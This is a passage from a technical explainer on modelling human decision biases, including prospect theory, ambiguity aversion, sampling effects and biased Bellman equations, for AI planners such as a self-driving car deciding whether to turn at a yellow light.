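Almost all of the difference comes from probability weighting. There are no losses here, so loss aversion plays no part, and the value function curves too slightly to change the choice. If the person used the true probability of 80% as the weight, the gamble would be worth 0.80 · 72.5 ≈ 58.0, slightly more than the value of the certain $100. The gamble becomes the worse option when the weight drops below 79.4%, so at γ = 0.61 the person would need slightly more than a 95% chance of winning to accept it. Even at γ = 0.715, which Bernheim and Sprenger estimated from their own participants, an 80% chance has a weight of 68.5%, and the person still takes the $100.

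### The fourfold pattern

It is tempting to conclude that people simply dislike risk, but the same formulas predict that they often seek it. Suppose an option gives a chance p of an amount x and otherwise nothing. Its certainty equivalent c satisfies v(c) = w(p) · v(x). Solving this for c gives

c = x · w(p)^(1/α)

The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out, so the formula also applies to losses, with δ in the weighting function. For gains, a person seeks risk when c is greater than the expected value p · x, that is, when w(p) is greater than p^α. For losses, they avoid risk under the same condition, because they would pay more than the expected loss to get rid of the gamble.

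The value function alone would produce caution over all gains and risk-taking over all losses. Weighting strengthens this tendency when the outcome is likely and opposes it when the outcome is unlikely. With the 1992 parameters, weighting wins when the probability is below about one in four. There are therefore four cases, known as the fourfold pattern:

| Option | Expected value | Median answer in 1992 | CPT formula | Attitude |
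|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | Avoids risk |
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | Seeks risk |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Seeks risk |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Avoids risk |

A person who follows this pattern might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance, paying more than the expected value for each. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. When the chance was 10% or less, 78% of choices about gains were risk-seeking and 80% of choices about losses were risk-averse.

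People overvalue small chances of winning even when real money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata with students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value on average. However, they showed little caution when gains were likely. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this lack of caution to the use of selling prices, because people usually ask more to sell a gamble than their choices imply it is worth.

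There is also little sign of a general taste for risk that a machine could measure once and use everywhere. In the 1992 data, a student's caution over likely gains was almost unrelated to their caution over unlikely losses, with an average correlation of 0.05. The correlation is low partly because of noise, since even answers to the same question in different sessions correlated at only 0.55. But students who were more cautious than others about gains tended to be less cautious about losses of similar probability.

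How much this changes a prediction depends on the odds. The rental-car driver, who faces a possible $500 ticket or a $100 late fee, minimises expected cost by accelerating if the chance of a ticket is below 20%. Under CPT, with costs counted from zero, the limit is about 18%, because the two distortions nearly cancel out at those odds. If the late fee were $400, the limit would be 80% by expected cost but about 93% under CPT. Between those two limits, a car that assumed an optimal driver would expect the other car to stop, but a driver who followed CPT would accelerate.

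### Do the weights really depend on rank?

Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) review plenty of evidence that people's attitudes to risk change with the probabilities. There is less evidence for the ranking step in cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Most experiments that estimate CPT use gambles with only two outcomes, and when one of those outcomes is zero, the ranked and unranked versions of the theory make identical predictions.

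Bernheim and Sprenger therefore used lotteries with three outcomes. In one, participants had a 40% chance of an amount X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. The researchers added $5 to the $24 and measured how much they could take off the $18 before participants no longer preferred the new lottery. This reduction shows how much weight participants give the $24 relative to the $18. If the weights don't depend on how the outcomes rank, X should not affect the reduction, because X is the same in both lotteries.

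In CPT, the weight on $24 depends on whether X is above or below $24. If X is $30 or more, $24 is the middle outcome and its weight is w(0.7) − w(0.4), or 16%. If X is between $18 and $24, $24 is the best outcome and its weight is w(0.3), or 32%. The weight on $18 is 47% in both cases. With the 1992 weights, and ignoring the slight curve of the value function, the reduction should rise from about $1.76 to $3.41 when X falls below $24. The actual averages were $4.34 and $4.32.

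Across all the probabilities tested, the weights changed by no more than 3% in either direction, while standard estimates of cumulative prospect theory implied changes of 22% to 46%. Participants did respond nonlinearly to the probabilities themselves, as prospect theory describes. This suggests that people distort probabilities without first ranking the outcomes.

Returning to the unranked version does not solve the problem, because its predictions also failed a test. Bernheim and Sprenger split one outcome of a lottery into two slightly different amounts. The unranked version predicts that the lottery's value will jump, as with the $100 and $99 ticket, and CPT predicts no jump. The value dropped instead. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complexity and pay less for lotteries with more outcomes, and that the certainty effect is a special case of this.

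Defenders of CPT replied that the experiment had measured shortcuts rather than preferences. Abdellaoui and colleagues counted 980 questions per participant, most of them about nearly identical lotteries with only a few dollars at stake. X always appeared in the same column for both lotteries, so participants could easily ignore it, and anyone who did would appear not to rank outcomes. Two earlier studies that tried to prevent such shortcuts had found that rank mattered. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated part of this objection. They ran a second experiment in which no amount was the same in both lotteries, and they still found no effect of rank.

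Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) then tested the other objections in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, running seven versions of the experiment with almost 700 people. They trained participants by having them draw from each lottery 18 times, and in six of the versions they asked for only 9 decisions. Some versions multiplied the amounts by 4 or 16, though the largest were hypothetical. The average reduction was $4.47 when X was the lowest amount, $4.34 when it was in the middle and $4.39 when it was the highest. The 1992 weights imply reductions of roughly $10.20, $3.40 and $1.80.

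Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, was not persuaded. He argues that the difference between the lotteries motivates people, and that most of the new versions had raised the amounts but not the difference. Only one version with real payments had a larger difference, $20 instead of $5, and he sees a possible effect of rank there. The reduction did change by about 15% in that version, but in the opposite direction from the one CPT predicts, so it hardly supports the theory. Wakker reports that Michael Birnbaum and others had found changes in this direction before, and he considers them a more serious problem for CPT than no change at all.

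Wakker's case against the proposed alternative is stronger. Of the experiments he surveyed on the number of outcomes, nine mostly found that people prefer gambles with more outcomes, three mostly found that they prefer fewer, and five found no clear tendency. Assuming a dislike of complexity also does not rule out absurdities such as the $6.90 lottery. Bernheim and Sprenger published a response in 2023, which Wakker (2024) rejects.

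Some evidence from outside the laboratory favours ranked weights. Bernheim and Sprenger mention a study of stock prices by Nicholas Barberis, Abhiroop Mukherjee and Baolin Wang, who treated each stock's last 60 monthly returns as a gamble with 60 equally likely outcomes. Ranked weights give more importance to the best and worst months, whereas unranked weights would treat all 60 alike. Ranked weights predicted later returns considerably better than expected utility did.

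The dispute doesn't affect predictions about the rental-car driver, who either gets a ticket or doesn't, or about the choice between $100 and $130. It matters for a robot whose partner faces many possible outcomes, because the robot's predictions then depend on the ranking step. Dropping that step would bring back the preference for plainly worse options, so CPT remains the more usable formula. But its weights are much less certain for choices with many outcomes than for simple gambles.

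## Unknown probabilities, misjudged control and impatience

Cumulative prospect theory starts from stated probabilities. Drivers rarely have these, so they guess the odds or learn them from experience. They may also overrate their skill or think only about the next few seconds. A planner that models drivers needs to represent each of these tendencies.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asked people to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, while the unknown urn could have any mix. A bet pays $100 if the person draws the colour they bet on. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on red or black.

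No probabilities can justify preferring the known urn for both red and black. Each preference implies that the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of producing that color, but every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity", and economists now call the dislike of it "ambiguity aversion". Some of the decision theorists he questioned kept to their choices even after thinking the conflict through, including L. J. Savage, whose axioms those choices violate.

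Ellsberg's better-known example has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. But if both bets also pay out on yellow, most prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Under expected utility, adding yellow to both bets shouldn't change which one people prefer, just as the shared outcome shouldn't matter in the Allais paradox.

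Maxmin expected utility is a formal model that fits these choices. The person considers a whole set C of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected utility within that set:

MEU(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the colour of the ball. Let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, and suppose the person thinks the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls. The bets then have these values:

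| Bet | Worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 winning balls of 90 | 0.33 |
| Black | 20 of 90 | 0.22 |
| Red or yellow | 50 of 90 | 0.56 |
| Black or yellow | 60 of 90 | 0.67 |

If C contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* that the formula describes everyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. The most distinctive condition is that a person who likes two options equally likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the urn with an unknown mix of the two colours gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix.

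The maxmin rule can change a prediction at the junction. Suppose the rental-car driver's best guess is a 15% chance of the $500 ticket, but anything from 10% to 30% seems possible. Accelerating costs $75 on average at the best guess, less than the $100 late fee, so the driver should accelerate. If utility is proportional to money, the maxmin rule evaluates accelerating at the 30% chance, where it costs $150 on average, so the driver stops.

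That prediction may well be wrong, because both of this driver's options involve losses. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested over 500 people and found the usual ambiguity aversion for gains of moderate likelihood. For losses and for unlikely outcomes, people were indifferent to ambiguity or even sought it. Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to like ambiguity when they know the probabilities but not the amounts.

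Even for moderate gains, people may be reacting to a difference in information rather than to the unknown odds. In most of these experiments, somebody else knows what is in the urn, and it is sensible to avoid betting against someone better informed. When Chen removed this difference in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, participants preferred the ambiguous bet.

The maxmin rule does not easily explain another version of the experiment. The person draws a ball, puts it back, draws again and wins if the two colours match. An urn with equal numbers of each colour gives a 50% chance of winning. An unknown mix can't give less, and a 60–40 urn, for example, gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Even so, 45% of participants preferred the known urn. Perhaps they disliked the unknown urn without working out what it meant for their chances. A planner that assumed a general aversion to unknown odds would therefore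 often be wrong, and nobody has a formula that reliably predicts when.

### Odds learned from experience

Drivers who have passed many yellow lights have some evidence about the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who learn odds from experience with people who read them. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options, with each point worth two cents. Half the students saw the amounts and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one random result. They could click as often as they liked before choosing the button that would determine their real payment.

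| Risky option | Certain option | Took the risk after reading the odds | Took the risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance to lose 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance to lose 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The students who sampled chose as if they gave too little weight to the rarer result of each gamble. They mostly ignored the 20% chance of winning nothing and the 10% chance of losing 32. The weighting function predicts the opposite for stated odds.

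Much of the difference comes from small samples. The students typically clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. A result with a 10% probability fails to appear in seven clicks 48% of the time. Eighteen of the 25 students who sampled the 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the 32. Averaged over all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. The order of the results also seemed to matter. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

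Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that sampling error explains the description-experience gap. If they are right, prospect theory might still work once it uses the frequencies that people saw. Barron and Ursino (2013) take up this debate in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig examined the question in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, using more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people chose how long to sample, they missed at least one possible result in 36% of cases.

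But sampling error did not explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities, and a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. However, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. So people who sample clearly see too few rare events, but it is much less clear how they weigh the ones they do see.

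The size of the gap also depends on the choice. It averaged 9.7 percentage points across the studies, but was about 20 points when one option was certain and almost zero when both were risky.

An AI system may therefore need different models for two people who face the same odds. Suppose that 5% of drivers who accelerate at a certain light get a ticket. A driver who has done so 20 times has a 36% chance of never having had one, and if so, might treat the risk as zero. A visitor who has read the 5% figure might give it too much weight. How well the laboratory results apply to such drivers is uncertain because, as *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) points out, most experiments use a simplified task with two options and numerical feedback. Drivers also learn from near misses and other people's stories.

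### Changing one term of the Bellman equation

A planner that predicts many steps of behaviour needs biases in a form that it can compute. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation and change one term for each bias. They let the reward r depend on the next state s′ as well, so the unbiased equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + ρ · V(s′) ]

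Replacing the maximum with a weighted average gives a noisy planner, and reshaping the reward r gives a loss-averse one. The other changes alter the transition probabilities T and how the planner treats future rewards.

An invented example with two states shows what they do. A delivery van is either running or broken down. Each day that it runs, the driver can drive carefully and earn 4 points, or drive fast and earn 5 with a 20% risk of finding the van broken down the next day. A broken van earns nothing and has a 50% chance of running again the next day. The discount factor ρ is 0.9. For a driver who is always careful, the values are

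V(running) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40

V(broken) = 0.9 · (0.5 · 40 + 0.5 · V(broken)) ≈ 32.7

A breakdown therefore loses the driver about 7.3 points. One day of fast driving earns an extra point but loses 0.9 · 0.2 · 7.3 ≈ 1.3 points of future value, so an unbiased driver is careful.

**Illusion of control.** People often overestimate their influence over chance events. Chan and colleagues represent this by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

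Tₙ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′)ⁿ / Σ T(s, a, s″)ⁿ

The sum runs over every possible next state s″. At n = 0 the person treats every possible result as equally likely, and at n = 1 they are unbiased. As n grows beyond 1, they act more and more as if the most likely result of each action were certain. With n = 2, the van driver treats the 20% risk as 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 5.9%. The loss they expect from a fast day falls to about 0.4 points, so they drive fast. They value a running van at 45.6 points, but its true value under constant fast driving is 37.7.

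**Optimism and pessimism.** Here the distortion depends on how good each result would be:

T_ω(s, a, s′) ∝ T(s, a, s′) · exp(ω · [ r(s, a, s′) + ρ · V(s′) ])

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled to sum to 1. A positive ω makes good results seem likelier, and a negative ω makes bad ones seem likelier. V is the person's own distorted estimate, so a computer has to solve for the probabilities and the values together. At ω = 0.1, the van driver thinks that fast driving carries a 12% risk of a breakdown and that a broken van has a 64% chance of running the next day, and drives fast. At ω = −0.1, the perceived risk is 43% and the perceived chance of repair is 25%. An unbiased driver would drive fast if doing so earned more than 5.3 points a day, but this pessimistic driver would want about 8.9.

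As ω becomes very negative, the person grows certain of the worst possible result and behaves like a maxmin decision maker who considers every distribution over the possible results.

Chan and colleagues also simulated an optimist on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes, where each move slipped sideways 20% of the time. Next to a hole, the best policy was to step directly away from it, whatever the rewards elsewhere. The optimist headed for the larger reward and risked falling in.

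**Short horizons.** The simplest way to model short-sightedness is to lower the discount factor. The van driver becomes reckless when ρ falls below about 0.77. Another way is to start with every value at zero and apply the Bellman equation only h times, so that nothing beyond h steps counts. With h = 1, the driver compares 5 points with 4 and drives fast. With h = 2, fast driving is still slightly better:

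Fast: 5 + 0.9 · 0.8 · 5 = 8.6

Careful: 4 + 0.9 · 5 = 8.5

A driver who looks three or more days ahead is careful. On the ice grid, a person who looked five steps ahead took a smaller reward nearby, while an unbiased person went around a hole to reach a larger one.

**Hyperbolic discounting.** With a constant discount factor, a day's delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion whether the delay comes now or next month. Hyperbolic discounters are more impatient about the near future. In the usual formula, a reward x after a delay of t days is worth

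x / (1 + k · t)

If k is 0.2, the person values $110 tomorrow at $91.67, so they prefer $100 today. But they value $110 in 31 days at $15.28 and $100 in 30 days at only $14.29, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

Chan and colleagues use a step-by-step version that William Alexander and Joshua Brown published in 2010:

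V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ] / [ 1 + k · V(s′) ]

At k = 0.01 it makes the van driver drive fast, and at k = 0.001 it makes them careful. But it does not reproduce the change of mind. If a single reward x lies t steps ahead, each step back in time replaces V with V / (1 + kV), which adds k to 1/V. The result is

1/V = 1/x + k · t

The values of 1/V for $100 after t days and $110 after t + 1 days differ by 1/100 − 1/110 − k, which does not depend on t. A person who follows this equation and prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow will therefore also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days.

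### What the translation gains and loses

A planner that can solve the Bellman equation needs only a small change to simulate any of these people many steps ahead. It can also combine biases, for example by giving an optimist a short horizon. Each bias becomes a number that can be raised or lowered. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) treats short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world responds to actions this way. Chan and colleagues relied on simulated people partly because an experimenter can't choose which biases a real person has.

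The van example also shows a difficulty. Quite different biases produce the same behaviour:

| Bias | The driver drives fast when |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | n is above about 1.24 |
| Optimism | ω is above about 0.04 |
| Low discount factor | ρ is below about 0.77 |
| Short horizon | h is 1 or 2 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | k is above about 0.005 |

A machine that observes only fast driving cannot tell these drivers apart, yet they would behave differently in other situations. If fast driving carried a 60% risk of a breakdown, the driver with n = 2 would estimate the risk at 69%, while the optimist with ω = 0.1 would estimate it at about 47%.

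This difference also raises doubts about the name "illusion of control". The formula exaggerates the probability of likely outcomes, even when the likely outcome is failure. At n = 2, a person whose plan has a 20% chance of success puts that chance at only 5.9%, which looks more like helplessness. The formula also cannot represent someone's belief that they can influence a fair coin, because 50% stays at 50% for every n. Chan and colleagues cite psychological research for the tendency, but that research does not establish this equation.

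The optimism formula has a similar problem with large stakes, because the distortion grows exponentially with the size of the outcome. At ω = 0.1, if a collision is 100 points worse than a safe passage, the optimist divides the odds of a collision by about 22,000, but divides the odds of a 10-point setback by only 2.7. Some drivers may be optimistic about small delays and still take collisions seriously, but no single ω describes them.

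Context and emotion are harder to model. The description–experience gap depends on how a person learned the odds and on whether a safe option is available, but a fixed n or ω can't reflect either. Mood can also affect how much people learn before they choose. In two experiments that Wulff and colleagues list, fearful participants sampled about 45 times, while happy participants sampled 28 times in one experiment and 6 in the other. The altered equations have no term for this because they assume the person starts with the true transition probabilities and then distorts them.

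## Why random error cannot stand in for a bias

Each bias described so far can lead a person to choose an option with a lower expected reward. The noisy-rational model also predicts such choices some of the time, and more often when β is lower, but lowering β can't account for a bias that leads most people to make them.

### The 50% ceiling

Suppose a person chooses between a better action b and a worse action a. Let d be the difference in expected reward, R(b) − R(a), which is positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the noisy-rational formula by exp(β · R(a)) gives

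P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · d))

Because β is never negative, exp(β · d) is at least 1, so P(a) is at most 50%. It reaches 50% only when β is 0.

Now suppose that 75% of people choose the worse action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's predicted probabilities q are from the actual frequencies p:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

The sum runs over the actions, and the result is zero when the predictions are exactly right. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence falls as the predicted share of the worse action rises towards 75%, so the best fit is a coin toss, at the ceiling of 50%:

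KL = 0.75 · ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

Collecting more data does not reduce this error. If 75 of 100 drivers chose the worse action, their choices would be about 480,000 times more probable under a model that predicted 75% than under the coin toss.

Other kinds of random error have the same limit. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, describe a wide class of models in which

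P(a) = F(v(a) − v(b))

Here v is the value of an option, and F is any increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x). Setting x to 0 shows that F(0) is 50%, so the option with the lower value is chosen at most half the time. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary between states, which can represent a person who is more reliable in some situations than in others. But the 50% limit still applies in every state where β is not negative.

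### One driver, three models

Consider an invented driver at a yellow light. Accelerating carries a 5% chance of a $500 ticket, and stopping costs $35 for certain. Accelerating costs $25 on average, so the optimal model predicts that the driver always accelerates. The noisy-rational model, with β = 0.1 per dollar, gives

P(accelerate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 · 10)) ≈ 73%

The risk-aware model uses CPT values instead. With the median parameters from 1992 and a reference point of zero, the 5% chance has a weight of 11.14%:

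V(accelerate) = −0.1114 · 2.25 · 500^0.88 ≈ −59.5

V(stop) = −2.25 · 35^0.88 ≈ −51.4

P(accelerate) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1 · 8.1)) ≈ 31%

The preference for stopping comes entirely from probability weighting. Loss aversion can't change which option is better when both are losses, and the curve of the value function makes accelerating more attractive.

The two models both use β = 0.1, but in different units. The noisy-rational model's β is per dollar, while CPT values are in dollars raised to the power 0.88. *Psychological parameters have units* (Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur) shows that the units of such a parameter depend on the person's risk aversion, so comparing it across people whose risk aversion differs is meaningless. One remedy is to convert the CPT values back into dollars. Accelerating is as bad for this driver as a certain loss of about $41, which is $6 worse than stopping, so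 β = 0.1 per dollar gives a 35% chance of accelerating. Kwon and colleagues also rescale the decision weights to add up to 1, which would lower the original 31% to about 19%. The exact percentage therefore means little, but for any positive β, the noisy-rational model puts the chance of accelerating above 50% and the risk-aware model puts it below.

A negative β would let the model exceed the ceiling. If 75% of drivers stopped, β = −0.11 would reproduce that share. But the same β implies that drivers become more likely to stop as stopping gets more expensive. If stopping cost $100, the model would predict that more than 99.9% of them stop.

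### From the prediction to the turn

Suppose the self-driving car loses 10 seconds if it waits. If it starts to turn and the other driver stops, it loses nothing. If the other driver accelerates, the car has to abandon the turn and loses 20 seconds. Turning therefore loses 20P seconds on average, where P is the chance that the other driver accelerates, so turning is better than waiting when P is below 50%.

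| Human model | Chance that the driver accelerates | Average cost of turning | Best action for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 20 seconds | Wait |
| Noisy-rational | 73% | 14.6 seconds | Wait |
| Risk-aware | 31% | 6.2 seconds | Turn |

A car that waits wastes 3.8 seconds on average if the risk-aware prediction is right, and a car that turns wastes 4.6 seconds if the noisy-rational prediction is right.

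In general, if waiting has a loss of W and a conflict has a loss of C, turning has the lower expected loss when P is below W/C. Two models of human behavior lead to different actions only if W/C lies between their predictions of P. A model may therefore have a much lower KL divergence than another without changing what the car does.

This matters at the junction because a real conflict there might be a crash. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, turning is worthwhile only when P is below 0.1%, and the car waits under all three models.

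The optimal model is dangerous when it wrongly predicts that the driver will stop. With a $400 late fee and an 85% chance of the $500 ticket, stopping is optimal, but a driver who follows CPT accelerates. The optimal model assigns accelerating zero probability, so the car turns no matter how bad a crash would be. The noisy-rational model also wrongly predicts that stopping is more likely, but at β = 0.1 it assigns accelerating a probability of about 8%, which is enough to make the car wait. Modeling random error can therefore protect a cautious machine even when the model fails to predict the driver's bias.

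### When the models agree

The optimal and risk-aware models disagree about the driver's preferred action only over a limited range of costs. If accelerating carries a chance p of losing x, an optimal driver accelerates when stopping costs more than p · x. Under CPT, the limit is the certainty equivalent, x · w(p)^(1/α). For a $500 ticket, the limits are as follows:

| Chance of a ticket | Optimal driver accelerates if stopping costs more than | CPT driver accelerates if stopping costs more than |
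|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 | $13 |
| 5% | $25 | $41 |
| 20% | $100 | $107 |
| 50% | $250 | $204 |
| 95% | $475 | $416 |

When the cost of stopping is outside the range between the two limits, both models predict that the same action is more likely. When it is far outside, they also predict nearly the same probability. At a 5% chance of a ticket and a $100 cost of stopping, the noisy-rational and risk-aware models both predict that about 99.9% of drivers accelerate if β is 0.1. People are less consistent, but participants in Kwon and colleagues' study chose the optimal action in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart.

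The required gap between the options depends on the odds. At a 1% chance of a ticket, the CPT limit is about two and a half times the expected cost, while at 20% it is 7% above the expected cost. An engineer can make this comparison before collecting any data and skip the more complicated model if the likely costs fall well outside the range.

### Is the better fit just flexibility?

Kwon and colleagues' risk-aware model has six free parameters: separate exponents for gains and losses, λ, γ, δ and β. The noisy-rational model has only β. A single question about the yellow light produces one number, the share of drivers who accelerate, and the risk-aware model can match any share:

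P(accelerate) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · λ · [w(0.05) · 500^α − 35^α]))

Changing the weighting function can make the bracket positive or negative, and changing β · λ can make the preference as strong as needed. An exact fit to one share is therefore not evidence for CPT. Because β and λ appear only as a product, they can't be estimated separately from the data. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their model could overfit when data are scarce, although they trained both models on the same amount.

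Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measured how much of CPT's success comes from flexibility in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* They used people's average certainty equivalents for 25 gambles over gains, and scored each model by how much of the possible improvement over expected value it achieved. They then fitted the same models to 100 sets of answers that were random except that a clearly better gamble never got a lower value.

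| What the model can adjust | Score on real answers | Average score on random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve and both weighting parameters | 95% | 71% |
| Both weighting parameters | 91% | 51% |
| Value curve and one weighting parameter | 84% | 57% |
| Value curve only | 18% | 19% |

The full model is flexible enough that it would have looked fairly successful even if people had answered at random. But flexibility does not explain all of its success, since probability weighting alone scored 40 points higher on the real answers than on the random ones. A curved value function alone did no better on real answers than on random ones. The two models with two parameters also differ in flexibility, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of it.

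A stricter test is to choose the parameters before seeing the data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) took parameters from earlier research and predicted answers to the same 25 gambles, this time measuring improvement over a guess halfway between the two prizes. CPT scored 64%, compared with 97% when fitted to the data. Expected utility, with parameters chosen the same way, scored 52%, and expected value, which has no parameters, scored 49%.

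The result was very different for 25 gambles over losses, where CPT with borrowed parameters scored −29%, worse than the halfway guess, and expected value scored about 39%. This casts serious doubt on the yellow-light calculation, which involves only losses and borrows its parameters from 1992. The problem was the parameters rather than the formula, because CPT scored 98% when fitted to the loss data. The fit required an exponent α of 1.40, far above most published estimates, mainly because people were so cautious about the two largest gambles. If α were 1.40 and nothing else changed, the invented driver would stop unless stopping cost more than about $104. The calculation would still predict that most drivers stop, but the figure of 31% would no longer hold.

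Einsiedler got better results from borrowed parameters by using them to describe a mixture of two types of people and predicting the whole spread of answers. CPT then scored 63% for losses and 70% for gains. A machine that interacts with many different drivers may therefore do better with several sets of parameters than with a single set for an average driver.

### Telling a bias from curved utility

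The 50% ceiling applies to whatever quantity the modeller puts into the formula. If that quantity is utility rather than dollars, a noisy-rational driver can also prefer to stop. Suppose that the pain of losing x dollars rises in proportion to x^κ. Stopping is then better if

0.05 · 500^κ > 35^κ

which is true when κ is above about 1.13. If the driver instead has logarithmic utility for total wealth, stopping is better for anyone with less than about $940. A majority who stop at this one light might therefore overweight the 5% chance, or they might simply find large losses especially painful.

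A second, related choice can separate these explanations. Suppose that stopping costs $50, and that there is now a 75% chance that the driver will owe nothing whatever they do. Stopping then carries a 25% chance of losing $50, and accelerating carries a 1.25% chance of losing $500. Under expected utility, the difference between the options shrinks to a quarter of its former size but keeps its sign, whatever the utility function. Random error can move the choices closer to an even split, but it can't reverse the majority. The risk-aware model predicts a reversal, with the share who accelerate falling from 75% to 40% at β = 0.1. (A real test should use larger probabilities, for which the weighting formula is more reliable.)

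The questions about $30 and $45 have the same structure, and the majority did reverse there. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that experiments of this kind reveal little without strong assumptions about random error. Smaller differences in utility lead to more mistakes, so a preference can appear to weaken when only the error rate has changed. For example, the noisy-rational model itself predicts a fall from 92% to 65% with the $50 cost of stopping. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked 900 people to value the options in money instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of the kind CPT predicts.

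Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the valuation method has its own biases, and that a stricter use of choices avoids the problem. They count only cases where the majority choice reverses, because the random errors they consider cannot produce a reversal under expected utility. By this standard, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the common ratio effect and 7% show the opposite. But in McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, the figure is 10% in each direction. The effect evidently depends on which gambles the researchers choose, so a planner shouldn't expect it everywhere.

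When people's preferences differ, random error can reverse the majority choice even though nobody's preference has changed. Suppose 40% of people always take a gamble, and the other 60% choose the safe option nine times in ten. The safe option then gets 54% of the choices. If dividing the chances of winning by four raises the second group's error rate as the noisy-rational formula predicts, the safe option's share falls to 38%. But this can't fully explain the result for $30 and $45. Under the formula, when differences in utility shrink to a quarter, a person's chance of choosing an option can fall by at most about 30% of its original value. The share choosing the $30 option, which was 78% when the $30 was certain, therefore could not fall below about 55%, but it fell to 42%. Other kinds of random error might allow a larger fall.

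Repeated choices by the same people give much stronger evidence. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times and recorded how long each answer took. People usually answer faster when they have a stronger preference. The researchers counted how often each person had chosen each option within a given response time. If one option was ahead whatever response time they used as the cut-off, that person must prefer it under a very wide range of assumptions about utility and random error.

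This method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases. In the three pairs of questions that tested the common ratio effect, between 52% and 65% of the students preferred the riskier option when neither option was certain, but only 9% to 14% did when the safer option was certain. Random error around expected utility can't explain that difference, at least for these students and gambles.

A machine that deals with one person for a long time can also learn from that person's repeated errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. If the machine treats the reward as known, the noisy-rational model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, because it treats each error as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that the person chooses a whole pattern of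 behaviour, with better patterns more likely. It updates its prediction after each action, so it soon predicts the longer route.

The hypothetical driver has a 27% chance of stopping under the noisy-rational model, so four stops in a row would happen only 0.5% of the time. That pattern would be good evidence against independent errors. But a driver with curved utility would also stop every time, so the machine would need to see the same driver face different odds to tell which explanation was right.

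## Planning many steps ahead with a biased person

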